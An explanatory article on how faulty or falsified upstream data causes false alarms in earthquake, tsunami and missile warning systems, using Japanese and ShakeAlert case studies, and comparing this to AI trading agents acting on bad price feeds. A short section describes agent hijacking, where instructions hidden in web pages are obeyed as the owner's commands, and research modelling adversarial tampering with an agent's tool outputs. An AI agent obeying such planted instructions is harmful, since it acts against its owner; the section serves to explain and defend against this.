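# AI agents acting on faulty data: lessons from earthquake, tsunami and missile warning systems

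## From a sensor reading to an automatic action

A public warning system detects a dangerous event, estimates how bad it will be, and alerts people and machines so that they can act before the danger reaches them. Governments run such systems for hazards such as earthquakes, tsunamis and missile attacks. Because time is short, software does much of this work, and some of the response is automatic too. Trains slow down and valves close when a message arrives, without anyone looking at it first. AI agents are AI models that choose and carry out actions through software tools, often over many steps. They are starting to play a similar role, acting on data that somebody else supplies.

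Both arrangements share a weakness. Suppose a railway's control system has one rule, to brake every train when it receives an earthquake alert. If the alert is false, the trains still stop, and an engineer who later inspects the control system will find that it worked. The error is in the upstream data, which is data a system receives from a source it does not control, such as a sensor network, a price service or a database. Upstream data often comes as a feed, a continuing machine-readable stream, and any person, program or machine that acts on a feed is a downstream user. The railway's control system is a downstream user, and testing it more would not have helped much because it followed its rule.

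### The chain

A warning starts with a sensor that measures a physical quantity such as ground motion or water pressure. The sensor's reading is transmitted to a processing centre, where software or an analyst estimates what kind of event would explain it, how large and where. The decision to issue an alert normally depends on whether the estimate reaches a threshold, the level of estimated danger or probability at which the system acts. The alert is then distributed to phones, sirens and control rooms, and people or machines act on it. If the alert turns out to be wrong, the sender issues a retraction, a message that withdraws it.

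*The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) divides ShakeAlert, which covers California, Oregon and Washington, into much the same parts, but its list ends at mass notification. The chain should also include action, where a false alert does its damage, and retraction, where the sender tries to limit that damage.

Systems later in the chain have less information than earlier ones. A processing centre can compare recordings from many stations, but a railway or phone app receives a location, a magnitude (the size of the earthquake at its source) and an expected intensity (the shaking at a given place) without the recordings needed to check them. Different organisations may also control different steps. According to the US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Early Warning Overview*, the agency issues a ShakeAlert message, and licensed "technical partners",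 including companies, public bodies and nonprofits, turn it into alerts for people or commands for equipment.

### Earthquakes, tsunamis and missiles

Earthquake early warning detects an earthquake that has already begun and sends alerts ahead of its most damaging waves. USGS puts the speed of primary or P-waves, which generally cause little strong shaking, at about 3.7 miles per second, and that of the more damaging secondary or S-waves, together with surface waves, at about 2.5. Data travels far faster than either. If a sensor is 10 miles from the epicentre, the P-wave reaches it in just under 3 seconds. If transmission, estimation and delivery take another 7 seconds, the alert reaches a town 60 miles from the epicentre about 10 seconds after the fault began to break. The S-wave arrives there at 24 seconds, so people have 14 seconds to get under a table. A town 20 miles from the epicentre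 gets no warning, because the S-wave arrives after 8 seconds.

A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, where few sensors were close to the source. In *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026) found that data from most stations arrived with a delay of under 2 seconds, yet the first magnitude estimate, 5.6, came 15 seconds after the earthquake began. The longest warnings before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds.

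Estimates also change while the system is deciding. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2026), a monthly record of early warnings, lists five public warnings for April 2026, issued between 7.5 and 19.8 seconds after detection. The slowest was for a large earthquake off the Sanriku coast on 20 April. The agency's first estimate, 5.3 seconds after detection, was magnitude 4.7. The estimate had risen to 7.1 by the time of the public warning, fell to 6.7 six seconds later, and was 7.5 at 39 seconds. The agency's provisional figure is now 7.7. Each whole step of magnitude means roughly 32 times the energy, so the first estimate understated the energy by a factor of more than ten thousand. Not all of that gap was error, since a large fault takes tens of seconds to finish breaking and the early waves cannot reflect the whole event. But a downstream user who acted on the first estimate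 would have been using a much lower magnitude than one who waited half a minute.

Tsunami warning centres have more time, so they can issue a first message and correct it as measurements arrive. Seismic waves travel about 100 times faster than a tsunami, according to *Tsunami Warning Centers*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Scientists on duty at NOAA's two centres can typically issue a first message for US and Canadian coasts within five minutes, using the earthquake's preliminary magnitude, location and depth. They may not yet have any measurement of a wave. Readings from harbour gauges and deep-sea pressure sensors, of which the US network has 39, normally arrive five minutes to two hours after the earthquake, depending on distance. The scientists then confirm, adjust or cancel the message. About 40 minutes after the Sanriku earthquake, an 80-centimetre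 wave reached a port on Japan's north-east coast, according to SBS's *Tsunami warning issued after powerful earthquake strikes off northern Japan coast*. The initial warning had been for three metres, and the authorities later lowered it to an advisory, according to Kent and Asada's *Strong earthquake hits off Japan's coast, tsunami advisory issued*.

Missile alerts start with radar or with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. The warning time depends mostly on how far away the launch was. In Israel, the air force detects the missile and the Home Front Command, the military's civil defence arm, warns the public. The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens* describes a map of around 1,700 areas, each with a fixed warning time of between 15 and 90 seconds. The command alerts the areas where it expects the missile or debris from an interception to land, so each alert depends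 on at least two forecasts. For launches from Iran, phones also receive an earlier notice. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported that this notice comes about ten minutes before impact. Fabian (2026), in *IDF*, a report for The Times of Israel, wrote that the notice usually comes four to eight minutes before the siren, but that the gap was one to three minutes on a bad evening and that sometimes there is no notice at all. Japan had a similarly short warning in September 2017. BBC's *North Korea missile* (2017) reports the launch at 06:57, the text alert at 07:00 and the missile over Hokkaido from 07:04.

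How much checking a system can do depends largely on the time available. Nobody can review an earthquake alert that must go out within ten seconds, but a tsunami centre can have a scientist check every message and still warn most coasts early. Missile warning falls in between, and an Israeli official told The Media Line that Israel's system has automatic, semi-automatic and manual modes.

### An AI agent with a price feed

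The agents discussed here are language models with tools attached. The model receives an instruction, calls a tool to fetch data, decides what to do based on the result, and calls another tool to do it. A large deployment began in late September 2026, when Robinhood, an American brokerage, opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. According to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, a customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and instructs it in plain English to make a single purchase or run a "Loop", which checks the market on a schedule and trades when certain conditions hold. Finder, a comparison site, listed Loops as coming soon, so they may have reached customers later than the rest.

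Customers with technical skills had been able to connect their own agents since May, and they had opened more than 150,000 accounts to do so. Roberts reports that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day for each account, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools available to these self-connected agents. One returns real-time quotes and the previous closing price for up to 20 stocks, another simulates an order and returns warnings, and another places the order. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives the sample instruction of buying $100 of a certain stock every time its price falls by 2 percent or more in a day. Suppose the stock closed yesterday at $50, so the rule applies at $49 or below. The true price is now $49.80, but the feed delivers $48.50.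 The agent correctly calculates a 3 percent fall from the faulty price and buys. A plausibility check, which rejects values that are impossible or inconsistent with other values, would easily have caught a price of $4.85, but $48.50 looks normal.

The agent's chain from data to action is shorter than a warning system's. Estimation, decision and action all happen inside one program, with no agency between the data feed and the order. The agent also has fewer ways to retract an action, because its tools let it cancel an open order but not undo a completed one. However, an agent that checks the market each morning has more time than an earthquake system, so it could fetch a second quote or wait a minute and lose very little.

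Robinhood restricts the agent to a dedicated account and lets customers cap the size of its trades. Finder reports that approval of each trade is on by default, but customers can switch it off. Robinhood warns that agents may "act on incomplete or outdated information" and leaves customers responsible for the trades. A cap on trade size keeps the loss from a bad quote small in one account, but it doesn't check whether the quote is correct, and a false quote could reach every agent that reads the same feed.

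### Faulty data, falsified data and hidden instructions

Faulty data is accidental and comes from a broken sensor, a software error or a connection that keeps delivering an old value. Data can also be falsified by someone who chooses a wrong value to influence what the downstream user does. An attacker can also give an agent commands rather than false information, by hiding them in the text of a web page or document. The agent then obeys them as if its owner had typed them. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this agent hijacking and says many current agents are vulnerable to it.

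Falsified or faulty data can cause the wrong action in both a siren controller and an AI agent that reads news and social media before it trades. The agent is also vulnerable to instructions hidden in the text it reads. The siren controller is largely immune to these because it reads only a few fixed fields and cannot follow written instructions.

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models deliberate tampering with the data an agent receives. It treats the agent as a function A that takes a query q and the state of its environment e, meaning everything its tools return, and produces a response A(q, e). An adversary cannot tamper with the model or its instructions but can replace e with an altered version τ(e). The attack works if A(q, τ(e)) differs from A(q, e). A miscalibrated sensor also replaces e with τ(e), and the agent sees the same thing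 in both cases. However, an attacker can search for a false value that looks plausible, while an accidental error may look plausible by chance. Zhan and colleagues also note that deferring to outside sources makes a model less likely to invent facts but more exposed when those sources are wrong.

A filter that keeps an agent from treating data as commands will stop some hijacking but won't stop a false price, because a false price contains no command. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI agents on computer-security puzzles, includes some traps that carry injected instructions. Others carry none and test whether deceptive evidence changes which explanation the agent trusts.

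### Authenticity and accuracy

A message can be authentic, meaning that it came from its stated sender, and still be inaccurate. Tools such as digital signatures let a receiver confirm the sender and detect any change made on the way, but they cannot show that the content is true. The magnitude 9.9 alert reported in Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) was authentic, since it came from the responsible agency, but its content was false. Conversely, a screenshot of a real tsunami warning forwarded by a stranger may be accurate but impossible to authenticate.

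Signatures help against someone who alters data between the sender and the receiver. They don't help if the data is falsified earlier, at the sensor or in the database, because the value is already false when the sender signs it. They are also nearly irrelevant to accidental faults. An agent that checks only whether a quote came from its usual provider would have accepted the $48.50.

### Four outcomes

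Whether an alert goes out and whether the danger is real are separate questions, which gives four possible results.

| | Dangerous event happens | No event, or a far weaker one |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert goes out** | Correct alert | False alarm |
| **No alert, or too weak an alert** | Missed alarm | Correct silence |

A false alarm is an alert for an event that did not happen or was far weaker than reported. ShakeAlert sent one in December 2025 for a Nevada earthquake that did not happen. A missed alarm is a dangerous event for which the system sent no alert or too weak an alert. Bad data can cause either. The Congressional Research Service counts 41 public ShakeAlert alerts between October 2019 and September 2023, and 12 earthquakes that the system missed, seven because it put them in the wrong place and five because it underestimated their magnitude.

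Sorting real cases into the table takes some judgement, because one alert can be correct for a town near the epicentre and a false alarm for a city at the edge of the warned area. Many ShakeAlert warnings sent through the federal wireless alert system arrived after the shaking had started, which amounts to a missed alarm for the recipient even if the agency's records show an alert. Correct silence is the hardest outcome to count, since it covers every quiet minute of the year. Including it would make almost any system look accurate, even one that never sent an alert.

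The trading agent has the same four outcomes. It can buy after a real price fall, buy after a false report of one, correctly hold back, or miss a real fall because its data feed is stale. Only the purchases appear in the account history, so a customer who reviews it has some chance of finding the false alarms but very little chance of finding the missed falls.

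## How one faulty sensor produces a false earthquake

Warning systems calculate magnitude rather than measuring it directly. A seismic station records the ground's acceleration, software converts that into displacement (how far the ground has moved from its resting position), and a central computer converts the largest displacement into a magnitude. A fault at the station introduces an error that carries through each conversion, and some conversions enlarge it. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) has published unusually detailed accounts of how this happens.

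Once the S-waves have reached a station on land, the formula in JMA's technical guide is

0.87 M = log₁₀ A + log₁₀ R + 0.0019 R − 0.005 D + 0.98

where M is the magnitude, A the largest displacement in units of 10 micrometres, R the distance from the station to the source in kilometres and D the depth of the source in kilometres. Because displacement enters as a logarithm, multiplying it by ten adds the same amount to the magnitude wherever it starts, namely 1/0.87 or about 1.15. A reading that is 20 percent too high therefore adds only 0.1. A reading a thousand times too high adds about 3.4, enough to turn a magnitude 4.5 into a 7.9.

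### A power failure at Futtsu

The station in Futtsu, a city on Tokyo Bay, belongs to a research institute's network called KiK-net, so even JMA gets its readings from another organization. On 1 August 2016, a power supply failure cut off only the accelerometer, and the station kept transmitting the unpowered sensor's output.

JMA later reconstructed the sequence for its expert panel. The vertical output jumped by about 1,000 gal (10 m/s², roughly the acceleration of gravity) and settled near that value. The two horizontal outputs pulsed to around 700 gal, then fell to zero. The station normally checks the first one to two seconds of a signal to decide whether it is noise, but a smaller disturbance just before the jump had triggered the detection, and the signal passed the check.

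One second after detection, at 17:09, the system forecast strong shaking near the station because the vertical reading had exceeded 100 gal. It estimated the magnitude at 9.0 after 3.3 seconds and at 9.1 after 11.1 seconds. The forecast gave intensity 7, the top of the Japanese scale, for the southern part of the region around Tokyo. No other station detected anything, and the system cancelled the forecast after 15.5 seconds. The public warning did not go out because it needs detections at two stations. At 17:12, the station sent a message with the detection time from three minutes earlier, which triggered a second false forecast that the system never cancelled.

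JMA converts acceleration into displacement with a filter that imitates an old mechanical seismometer, in which a pendulum under a steady pull comes to rest off-centre. Given the false acceleration, the filter produced a displacement of about 10 metres, although the ground had not moved. For a source 10 km directly below the station, the formula correctly converts that displacement to magnitude 9.1.

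JMA's *平成28年8月1日に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）の原因等について* (2016), published eleven days later, also attributes a forecast at 7:36 the same morning to a power-supply failure. JMA wrote that lightning might have caused the damage, but that it had found no trace that could prove this.

### Noise merged with a real earthquake

A bad reading can also corrupt the estimate of an earthquake that other stations are recording correctly. On 20 October 2016 a magnitude 5.3 earthquake struck north-eastern Chiba Prefecture. Just beforehand, JMA's station at Ashikaga, further inland, had picked up noise. According to JMA's *10月20日11時49分頃の千葉県北東部を震源とする地震に関する緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2016), the software treated the noise and the earthquake as a single earthquake. Its third forecast put the source hundreds of kilometres away, off Mie Prefecture, at a depth of 360 km and with a magnitude of 7.2.

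To locate an earthquake, the software looks for a source from which the waves would have reached each station when that station detected them. Presumably no source near Chiba could account for the false arrival at Ashikaga, and a deep, distant one fit better. An error in location also causes an error in magnitude, because the formula corrects every displacement for distance and depth. The system also uses the location to predict when the S-waves will arrive. Until shortly before then, it uses a separate formula for P-waves, which usually gives a larger magnitude for the same displacement. If the estimated source is too far away, the predicted arrival is too late, and the system can apply the P-wave formula to S-waves.

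JMA published no intensities with the third forecast. It never does for sources deeper than 150 km, because its formula for shaking is based on earthquakes no deeper than about 50 km and overstates the shaking from deep ones. JMA told a review panel that some commercial providers calculated intensities themselves from the forecast's location and magnitude, which caused some confusion. Those providers had not applied JMA's 150 km limit.

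The agency was already developing a better way to locate earthquakes. The new method scatters many hypothetical sources across the map, scores each against the arrival times and amplitudes together, and treats a reading that fits badly as a possible separate event. When JMA ran it on the October data, it excluded the noise from Ashikaga and gave a reasonable location and magnitude. JMA also tested it on 101 events from April 2016, when earthquakes around Kumamoto were overlapping. The share of forecasts within one step of the observed intensity rose from 68 to 83 percent. The method went into operation that December.

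### A value held too long

The August 2025 error came from a rule for handling bad data. JMA has a line of seabed stations off central Japan, each with a velocity sensor and an accelerometer. If either instrument gave a reading outside a set range, the software repeated the last value from both for several seconds. On 18 August, a real magnitude 4.6 earthquake pushed the velocity sensors at two stations out of range. The software froze the accelerometer readings too and calculated displacement from the frozen values. According to JMA's *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025), the magnitude estimate briefly reached 6.4, with a forecast of intensity 4 for four prefectures, but the strongest shaking recorded was intensity 2.

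An idealised calculation shows why holding an acceleration is dangerous. If the ground starts at rest and accelerates at a constant rate a for t seconds, it moves a distance

d = ½ a t²

so 0.1 m/s² held for 5 seconds implies a displacement of 1.25 metres. Real shaking reverses direction, and most of the movement cancels out. A steady vibration with the same peak acceleration, repeating twice a second, moves the ground only about 0.6 millimetres either side of its resting position. A limit on acceleration could not tell these two signals apart, since both peak at 0.1 m/s². And because time enters as a square, holding the value for 10 seconds would imply 5 metres.

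The actual error was smaller. In JMA's formula for seabed stations, a tenfold increase in displacement raises the magnitude by about 1.1. Assuming the location was right, a displacement roughly 40 times too large would therefore raise the magnitude from 4.6 to 6.4. JMA discards the highest magnitudes from seabed stations as suspect before it uses the rest, but this may have helped less than usual because two stations froze at the same time.

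Filling the gap with zeros, the obvious alternative, had already caused a false warning on the same seabed network. On 8 August 2013 a hardware fault at the network's relay station on shore attached wrong times to some readings, and the software replaced those readings with zeros. The resting output of these accelerometers is not exactly zero, so the sudden change looked like violent shaking. The change coincided with a magnitude 2.3 earthquake too weak to register on the intensity scale. The system estimated a magnitude of 7.8 and issued a public warning.

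JMA's *平成25年8月8日の過大予測事例への対応について* (2014) describes a remedy that holds the sensor's last value and keeps the affected data out of the warning calculation. Holding works well while the seabed is still, because the last value is then the sensor's resting output. During an earthquake, the last value can come from any point in a swing. In 2025, the software nevertheless used the held values to calculate the magnitude.

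JMA corrected the range and brought the two stations back into use after a week. Leaving them off for longer could have delayed warnings. When the whole seabed line failed in July 2025, JMA told users that warnings for earthquakes in the area could come up to 12 seconds later than usual.

### Rejecting the impossible

After the Futtsu error, the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) first stopped using all 15 KiK-net stations that needed work on the same kind of power supply. This could delay detection of a shallow earthquake near one of them by up to about 4 seconds. JMA then announced two plausibility checks that would let it use the stations again, and both took effect on 14 December 2016.

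One check limits displacement to 2.0 metres. If a station's signal exceeds that, the software treats everything the station sends afterwards as noise. In the records that JMA examined, the largest displacement in a real earthquake was about 1 metre, at Nishihara in the magnitude 7.3 Kumamoto earthquake of April 2016. JMA considered a limit that would start low and rise with time, since real displacement takes time to build up. It chose a fixed limit because a signal could cross a rising one repeatedly, and because other stations soon provide a comparison anyway.

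The other check caps the magnitude at 7.0 for as long as only one station has detected the event. JMA derived the figure from an empirical relation between magnitude and T, the number of seconds a fault takes to finish breaking:

log₁₀ T = 0.5 M − 2.3

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake takes about 160 seconds to reach its full size, so nobody could identify one from 3 seconds of data at a single station, although the system had appeared to do so. In 99.4 percent of past alerts, a second station detected the earthquake within 15 seconds of the first. According to the relation between magnitude and duration, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake also takes about 15 seconds. A second station should therefore normally detect an earthquake, and so remove the cap on single-station magnitude estimates, before the earthquake grows larger than the cap allows.

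The displacement limit would not be enough on its own. A false reading just under 2 metres still gives magnitude 8.3 for a source 10 km below the station. The cap lowers that to 7.0, which would still cause a false alarm, but over a much smaller area. Neither check would have stopped the first forecast at Futtsu, which needed only an acceleration above 100 gal.

Both checks could also suppress a real signal. If a station ever records more than 2 metres of displacement in an actual earthquake, it will probably be one of the closest to the fault, and the software will discard its data when they matter most. The limit is twice the largest known displacement, but that record was only eight months old when the limit took effect. Seismologists have few measurements from very close to large ruptures, so I would not put much weight on the maximum so far.

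The cap carries less risk, because a forecast for magnitude 7.0 still goes out and a second detection removes the limit. It would understate a great earthquake only where the second station took longer than about 15 seconds to detect it. The expert panel advised the Japan Meteorological Agency to reconsider the cap if the density of stations changes. An outage at neighbouring stations also changes that density.

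JMA has since added a check on the estimate itself. If stations near the supposed source are shaking much less than the magnitude implies, the system rejects the source and keeps its previous estimate. JMA can do this because a second method, which predicts shaking directly from the shaking at stations within 30 km, keeps running when the first produces no usable estimate.

### Six kinds of data fault

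Limits on the size of readings do little to catch errors within the normal range. On 24 August 2009 a contractor updated software at the Chiba-Miyoshi station and, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA), also worked on the early-warning software, which was not part of the job. A new rounding step added 0.5 in the wrong unit, so the station sent a displacement of 25 micrometres as 525. The next morning JMA's system estimated the magnitude of a 4.1 earthquake as 6.6 and issued a public warning. A displacement of half a millimetre is normal in an earthquake, so it would pass the 2-metre limit.

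A system can report a false earthquake even when every sensor reading is correct. On 8 June 2026, stations in north-eastern Japan picked up waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines, and the system attributed them to a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in Miyagi Prefecture. The Japan Meteorological Agency forecast intensity 4, but no station in Japan recorded even intensity 1 at the time.

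These cases fall into six kinds of fault, and the Futtsu station produced three of them in about three minutes.

| Fault | What arrives | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | A brief, extreme value | Horizontal pulses at Futtsu | A limit on size, or a comparison with nearby stations |
| Stuck value | A value that no longer follows the real quantity | Vertical output at Futtsu, settled near 1,000 gal | A test for natural variation |
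| Stale value | An old reading that looks current | The 17:12 message from Futtsu | A limit on age, which JMA set at 3 seconds for such messages |
| Gap filled by software | A substitute for a missing or rejected reading | Zeros in 2013, repeated values in 2025 | A label on substitutes that keeps them out of the calculation |
| Wrong unit | A value on the wrong scale, often believable | The rounding error of 2009 | A comparison of outputs before and after an update |
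| Formula used outside its range | Correct readings, invalid result | Intensities for a source 360 km deep | A refusal to calculate outside the range |

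## Why several sensors can agree and still be wrong

The usual way to catch a broken sensor is to compare its readings with those of nearby sensors. The Japan Meteorological Agency sent no public warning over the Futtsu error because only one station had detected anything. The comparison works only if the stations don't go wrong together. ShakeAlert requires four stations to agree, and in December 2025 five of them agreed on an earthquake that had not happened.

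### How ShakeAlert combines its stations

About 1,400 seismic stations contribute to ShakeAlert, according to *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes the software that went live in March 2024. A program called EPIC is almost always the first to detect an earthquake. It records a trigger when it detects the onset of a P-wave at a station, and it needs triggers from at least four stations before it calculates a location and magnitude.

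The triggers can use very short stretches of data. Lux and Henson (2024), in *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier*, give the minimum as one second of data from one station and half a second from three others. EPIC's predecessor accepted 0.2 seconds from each of four stations, according to *Quantifying the Value of Real-time Geodetic Constraints for Earthquake Early Warning* (2019). It also applied regional rules for the spread of triggering stations that accounted for network density. Where today's network is dense, the first alert for a shallow earthquake typically goes out 4 to 6 seconds after the earthquake begins.

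EPIC gives more weight to the stations with the longest P-wave recordings, so one or two of the four can largely determine the first magnitude estimate. ShakeAlert adopted this weighting because the old method was slow to recognise large earthquakes. McGuire and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes EPIC more sensitive to a station with an unusually large reading, and that it tended to overestimate magnitudes in tests. To reduce the effect of such errors, ShakeAlert confines alerts to within 100 km of the epicentre for the first five seconds. When an earthquake struck near Prattville, California, in May 2023, the first estimate was 6.4, but it fell to 5.5 within those five seconds. The restriction kept an unnecessary emergency alert from reaching Sacramento.

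A second program, FinDer, estimates the position and length of the breaking fault from the pattern of peak shaking. ShakeAlert treats an EPIC result and a FinDer result as the same earthquake if each has at least three stations within 50 km of a station that the other used, with peak shaking no more than 60 seconds apart. FinDer can expose a bad calculation by EPIC, but both programs depend on the same seismic network. Likewise, ShakeAlert's eight servers protect against a computer failure, but they can all calculate the same false earthquake if they all receive the same false readings.

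### The false earthquake of 4 December 2025

At 8:07 a.m. local time, ShakeAlert issued a message for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 14 miles east of Carson City, Nevada. The automatic summary produced five minutes later lists five stations (ShakeAlert, 2025). It forecast moderate shaking in Carson City after about 7 seconds, light shaking in Reno after about 12, and weak shaking in Sacramento, 116 miles away. The magnitude was above the 5.0 needed for a federal wireless alert, and the MyShake app and phone operating systems delivered alerts too. Alerts went as far as San Francisco, according to *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* in the New York Times (Graff, 2025).

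The estimate was believable. ShakeAlert (2024) recorded a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake 39 miles east of Carson City almost exactly a year earlier, and ShakeAlert lists a message for another 5.7 in the same area in April 2026. The limits Japan introduced after Futtsu would probably not have helped, because they apply only to extreme readings and single-station detections.

The alert was false, but a ShakeAlert spokesman said that at least four stations in Nevada had reported shaking, which would normally mean that the ground had moved. The system's chief scientist said that the data appeared to come from five sensors. FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* reported that scientists were examining whether an algorithm was at fault.

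Six days later Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress from California, wrote to the director of USGS. They asked why several stations would report shaking when there was none, what safeguards ShakeAlert had for checking anomalous readings, how USGS was working with emergency managers to reduce future disruption, and what criteria an alert must meet before it goes out. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the alert drew attention to federal cuts and layoffs. The Department of the Interior, which oversees USGS, replied that the cause was "purely technical".

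On 13 January 2026, USGS explained the five stations' readings. According to its *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), three stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres had malfunctioned. A fourth had a faulty seismometer. The fifth, in a built-up area, had triggered on local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to matter. The political argument remains unsettled because the explanation leaves open whether staffing or maintenance contributed to the faults.

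The five false readings therefore came from three separate faults. The communications fault accounted for three stations, one short of the minimum, so either of the other two could have supplied the fourth. A single power system may have caused most of the false readings. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, told the Times that a faulty power system at one station had played a role, and Angela Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said the malfunctioning station had created data transmission problems. The power system explains most of the false readings only if those were the problems that affected the three stations. USGS did not mention the power system in January, so this is a guess.

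Lux also said the system should have discarded the bad data. USGS wrote that ShakeAlert's safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient" but did not say what those safeguards were. Lux and Henson had already been running a version of EPIC in real time, with a machine-learning filter for false triggers, since April 2023.

It is unclear why the stations that recorded nothing did not prevent the alert. A real magnitude 5.9 earthquake would have shaken many more than five stations within seconds. Western Nevada has good coverage, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *Nevada Seismological Laboratory and US Geological Survey planning ShakeAlert earthquake warning program*, so many quiet stations should have been nearby. A check like Japan's newer one, which compares an estimate with the shaking at nearby stations, might have stopped the Nevada alert if ShakeAlert had run it before the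 first message or during the five-second pause.

Soon after the alert, operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations, much as Japan did with its suspect stations in 2016. USGS promised to change how the software recognises and processes false triggers, but it does not appear to have published a final report or announced a specific change since January.

Lux called the Nevada alert the first mistaken warning since alerts began in October 2019, but that depends on what counts as a mistake. In *CEEWS*, a presentation on the California system, Marty counts 106 true alerts and three false ones up to August 2024, but the three false alerts were for real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1303* lists the Nevada alert as a failure of an AI system. The software failed to reject the false readings, but they began in the equipment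 that supplied its data.

### A false trigger that helped

Spurious triggers had also affected ShakeAlert a year earlier, during the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino on 5 December 2024, which also led to a tsunami warning. Lux and colleagues found that station CE.89101 had triggered too early, on something other than the earthquake. By chance, the false trigger kept the estimated location accurate, and with it the estimated magnitude. EPIC's first location was only 10 km from the true epicentre.

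Nearly all the stations are on one side of an offshore earthquake, so small timing errors can move its estimated location a long way. In 2016, the noise at Ashikaga moved the estimated location of a Japanese earthquake hundreds of kilometres in the wrong direction. At Cape Mendocino, the error happened to move the estimate in the right direction.

Phones in California and Oregon received about five million alerts for the Cape Mendocino earthquake, and a school district used a district-wide ShakeAlert system for the first time. Anyone who judged the system by its alerts would have recorded a success and had no reason to check station CE.89101. But Lux and colleagues list handling spurious triggers among the problems the earthquake exposed. Reviews that start only after a bad alert would miss cases like this, where faulty data led to a good alert.

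### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose that each of five stations has a probability of 0.01 of triggering falsely in some short period, and that a fault at one has nothing to do with faults at the others. The probability that all five trigger falsely is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻¹⁰

or 1 in 10 billion. Now suppose that three of the stations share a communications link. The link fails with probability 0.001, and when it fails, all three trigger. The other two stations are still independent, so the probability becomes about

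0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷

or 1 in 10 million. False agreement is now a thousand times more likely, even though the link is ten times less likely to fail than any one station is to trigger falsely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several apparently separate sources wrong at once.

ShakeAlert needs only four stations, however, so the chance of at least four false triggers is more relevant.

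| | All five trigger falsely | At least four of the five do |
|---|---|---|
| Every station independent | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 20 million |
| Three stations share a link | About 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 50,000 |

With a shared link, one link failure and one ordinary false trigger are enough to produce a false earthquake. These probabilities are only illustrative. If the real ones were this high in each minute, these five stations alone would produce a false earthquake about every five weeks. The comparison also holds for much smaller probabilities. Assuming that the stations are independent when three of them share a link underestimates the risk by a factor of hundreds.

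Adding stations behind the same link does very little. If a link fails with probability c, and each of the n stations on it also triggers falsely by itself with probability p, the probability that all n trigger together is

P = c + (1 − c) pⁿ

Suppose the chance of a fault that makes every station wrong at once (c) is 0.001, and each station otherwise has a 0.01 chance of being wrong on its own (p). The chance that all the stations are wrong together (P) is then about 0.011 for one station, 0.0011 for two and 0.001001 for three. Even with a hundred stations it would stay at about 0.001, because adding stations doesn't reduce the chance of a shared fault.

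### Thousands of phones

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts has far more sensors than any seismic network. When the accelerometer in a stationary phone detects sudden shaking, the phone sends a message with its approximate location to Google's servers. The servers search for an earthquake that would explain the messages and declare one when the fit is good enough (Dumé, 2025, *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes*). In *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, published in Science, Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) report that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. It sent alerts for about 60 of them, totalling 18 million alerts a month across 98 countries.

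Google's Android earthquake warning system seldom reports an earthquake that did not happen. *Google turns 2 billion smartphones into global earthquake warning system*, an online article that cites Live Science, reports that three of the 1,279 alerts issued up to March 2024 were false, with thunderstorms among the causes. Seismologists quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones* also mention mass vibrations as a cause, and say that improved algorithms have reduced such errors.

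Those causes all reach many phones at once. If somebody drops a phone, the servers can ignore it because the phones around it are still. But thunder can rattle every phone in a neighbourhood, and more phones there only make the false signal look stronger. Timing is a better test, because sound travels at about a third of a kilometre per second and P-waves at about six, so thunder should spread across a city far too slowly to pass for an earthquake. This test only works if the phones are spread over a wide enough area.

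Brazil had a false alarm after that count, on 14 February 2025. Google's warning system sent phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro two alerts for earthquakes off the coast near Ubatuba. Neither Brazil's seismograph network nor international ones had recorded any, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025). PhoneArena's *Google's early warning system fail causes its deactivation in an entire country* put the supposed magnitude at up to 5.5 and reported that the cause of the false alarm was not yet known.

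The alerts can also disturb the sensors. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) examines a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara, Turkey, in April 2025, for which Google alerted more than 16 million users. An aftershock followed about two minutes later. Google's system estimated its magnitude at 4.1, too low for an alert, while regional agencies' estimates ranged from 4.7 to 5.9. The researchers, most of them at Google, suggest that people handling their phones after the first alert may have reduced the number of phones that could detect the aftershock. Waves still arriving from the main earthquake also made the magnitude harder to estimate.

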